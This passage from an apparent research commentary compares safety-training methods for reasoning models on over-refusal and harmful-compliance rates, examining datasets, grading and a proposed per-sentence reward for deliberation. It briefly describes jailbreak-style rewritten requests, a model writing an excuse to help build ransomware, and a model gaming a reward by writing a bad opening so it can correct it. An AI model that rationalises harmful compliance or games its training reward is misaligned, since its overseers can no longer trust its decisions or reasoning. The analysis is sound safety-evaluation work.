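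Harder test requests probably explain much of the difference in over-refusal between the two studies. Before any training, Qwen3-8B refused 0.8% of XSTest requests in one study and 1.1% in the other. Ri and colleagues used three other collections for their main comparison, and the same model refused 6 to 8% of requests on two of them.

Harder requests can't fully explain the difference in harmful compliance. Ri and colleagues used 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written requests about risks to national security and public safety. If the RAPO model had complied with every FORTRESS request and 7.4% of the WildJailbreak requests, its overall rate would still have been only 26%.

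The studies also report different compliance rates for Qwen3-8B before training. It complied with 62% of WildJailbreak requests in the RAPO paper and 86% in Ri and colleagues' tests. Training can't have caused that gap, so some of it must come from the choice of requests, the settings or the grading. Ri and colleagues used four classifiers to identify refusals and counted every other answer as compliance, so an answer that avoids the harmful part of a request without refusing counts as harmful compliance.

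In SafeRemind's original results, when an attacking model rewrote the requests, Llama Guard classified 91% of the answers as safe, but only 47% contained the wording of a refusal. The same answers could therefore give a harmful-compliance rate of 9% or 53%, depending on the measure.

Ri and colleagues also changed some of the methods:

- They moved PSR's checks from the answer into the trace and allowed at most four rounds of checking. If a round is a single check, four of them cover only the first 128 tokens, which may be why PSR did nothing for Qwen3-8B.
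- Their SafeRemind reacted to a drop in entropy relative to the previous few tokens, not to a fixed threshold, and could insert three reminders instead of one.
- They adapted RAPO to the trace formats of Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, the two models in which it made both errors worse. It improved calibration in the two models that needed no such changes.
- They trained STAR-1 on its harmful requests alone, while SafeKey's data also included the harmless ones. This may explain why Qwen3-8B refused fewer harmless requests with SafeKey.

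The comparison used the published training settings for most methods on every model. This treats the methods equally, but settings chosen for one model may suit another badly. The results are therefore good evidence that these methods don't transfer reliably between models and test sets, but weaker evidence of how well each could work if carefully tuned for a particular model.

### Is deliberation worth having for its own sake?

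If two models made the same decision on every request, the one that deliberated less would usually be preferable because it would be faster and cheaper to run. The main exception is when a developer reads the reasoning traces to find out why a model acted as it did. A trace containing doubts that didn't influence the answer can mislead the developer even when the answer is right.

Nobody can test every request. Deliberation is valuable mainly because it protects against a wrong first impression, especially when a request is disguised in an unfamiliar way. It helped gpt-oss-120b in this way when the model had to piece together a request scattered through a long document. A test of familiar requests could miss this benefit entirely, because a model can do well on them by recognizing them at once.

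More deliberation does not guarantee better decisions. With SafeRemind, the number of influential changes of direction in gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.09 to 0.13 per trace, one of the two exceptions among the 24 comparisons. Its safety calibration barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30. A developer who has to choose between the two should prioritize better decisions on new and varied requests, and treat deliberation as one possible way to get them.

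### Rewarding thinking that corrects a decision

Ri and colleagues call for training that rewards real deliberation. Their measure of a sentence's effect would be a poor reward, because it measures how far the answers moved in the direction the sentence favors, not whether they improved. Suppose a model is 90% likely to refuse a request for ransomware, writes an excuse for helping, and is then only 10% likely to refuse. The excuse would score +0.8, nearly the maximum.

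A better reward would track $c_t$, the probability that the model will end with the right decision if it continues from point $t$ of its trace. The value of the passage between two points is then

$$c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}$$

and the excuse scores −0.8.

Applying this to the whole trace adds little to the ordinary reward for a correct final decision. The probability of a right decision before any thinking, $c_0$, is the same for every response to a given request, so it cancels out when training compares those responses with one another. Starting the measurement after the opening sentence would be worse, because a model could then get a higher reward by writing a bad opening and correcting it.

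The measure is more useful for assigning credit within a trace. If one sentence out of fifty exposes a disguised request, training could reinforce only that sentence. The passages' gains and losses add up to the overall change since the start, so a model can't raise its total by making a mistake and then correcting it.

Such a reward would take a lot of compute. With eight sampled continuations, an estimate of $c_t$ near 50% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so most real effects would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. With 100, the standard error falls to 5 points, but the model has to finish its response 100 times from each point. Training would also need requests on which the decision can go either way, because passages written after the outcome is fixed would receive almost no reward. Most changes of direction in Ri and colleagues' experiments came after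 that point.

For requests with no agreed right decision, such as the firework question, $c_t$ would have to measure the expected quality of the answer, perhaps using OpenAI's product of safety and helpfulness. A passage would then earn credit if it led the model to leave out a dangerous figure, even though its decision to help did not change.
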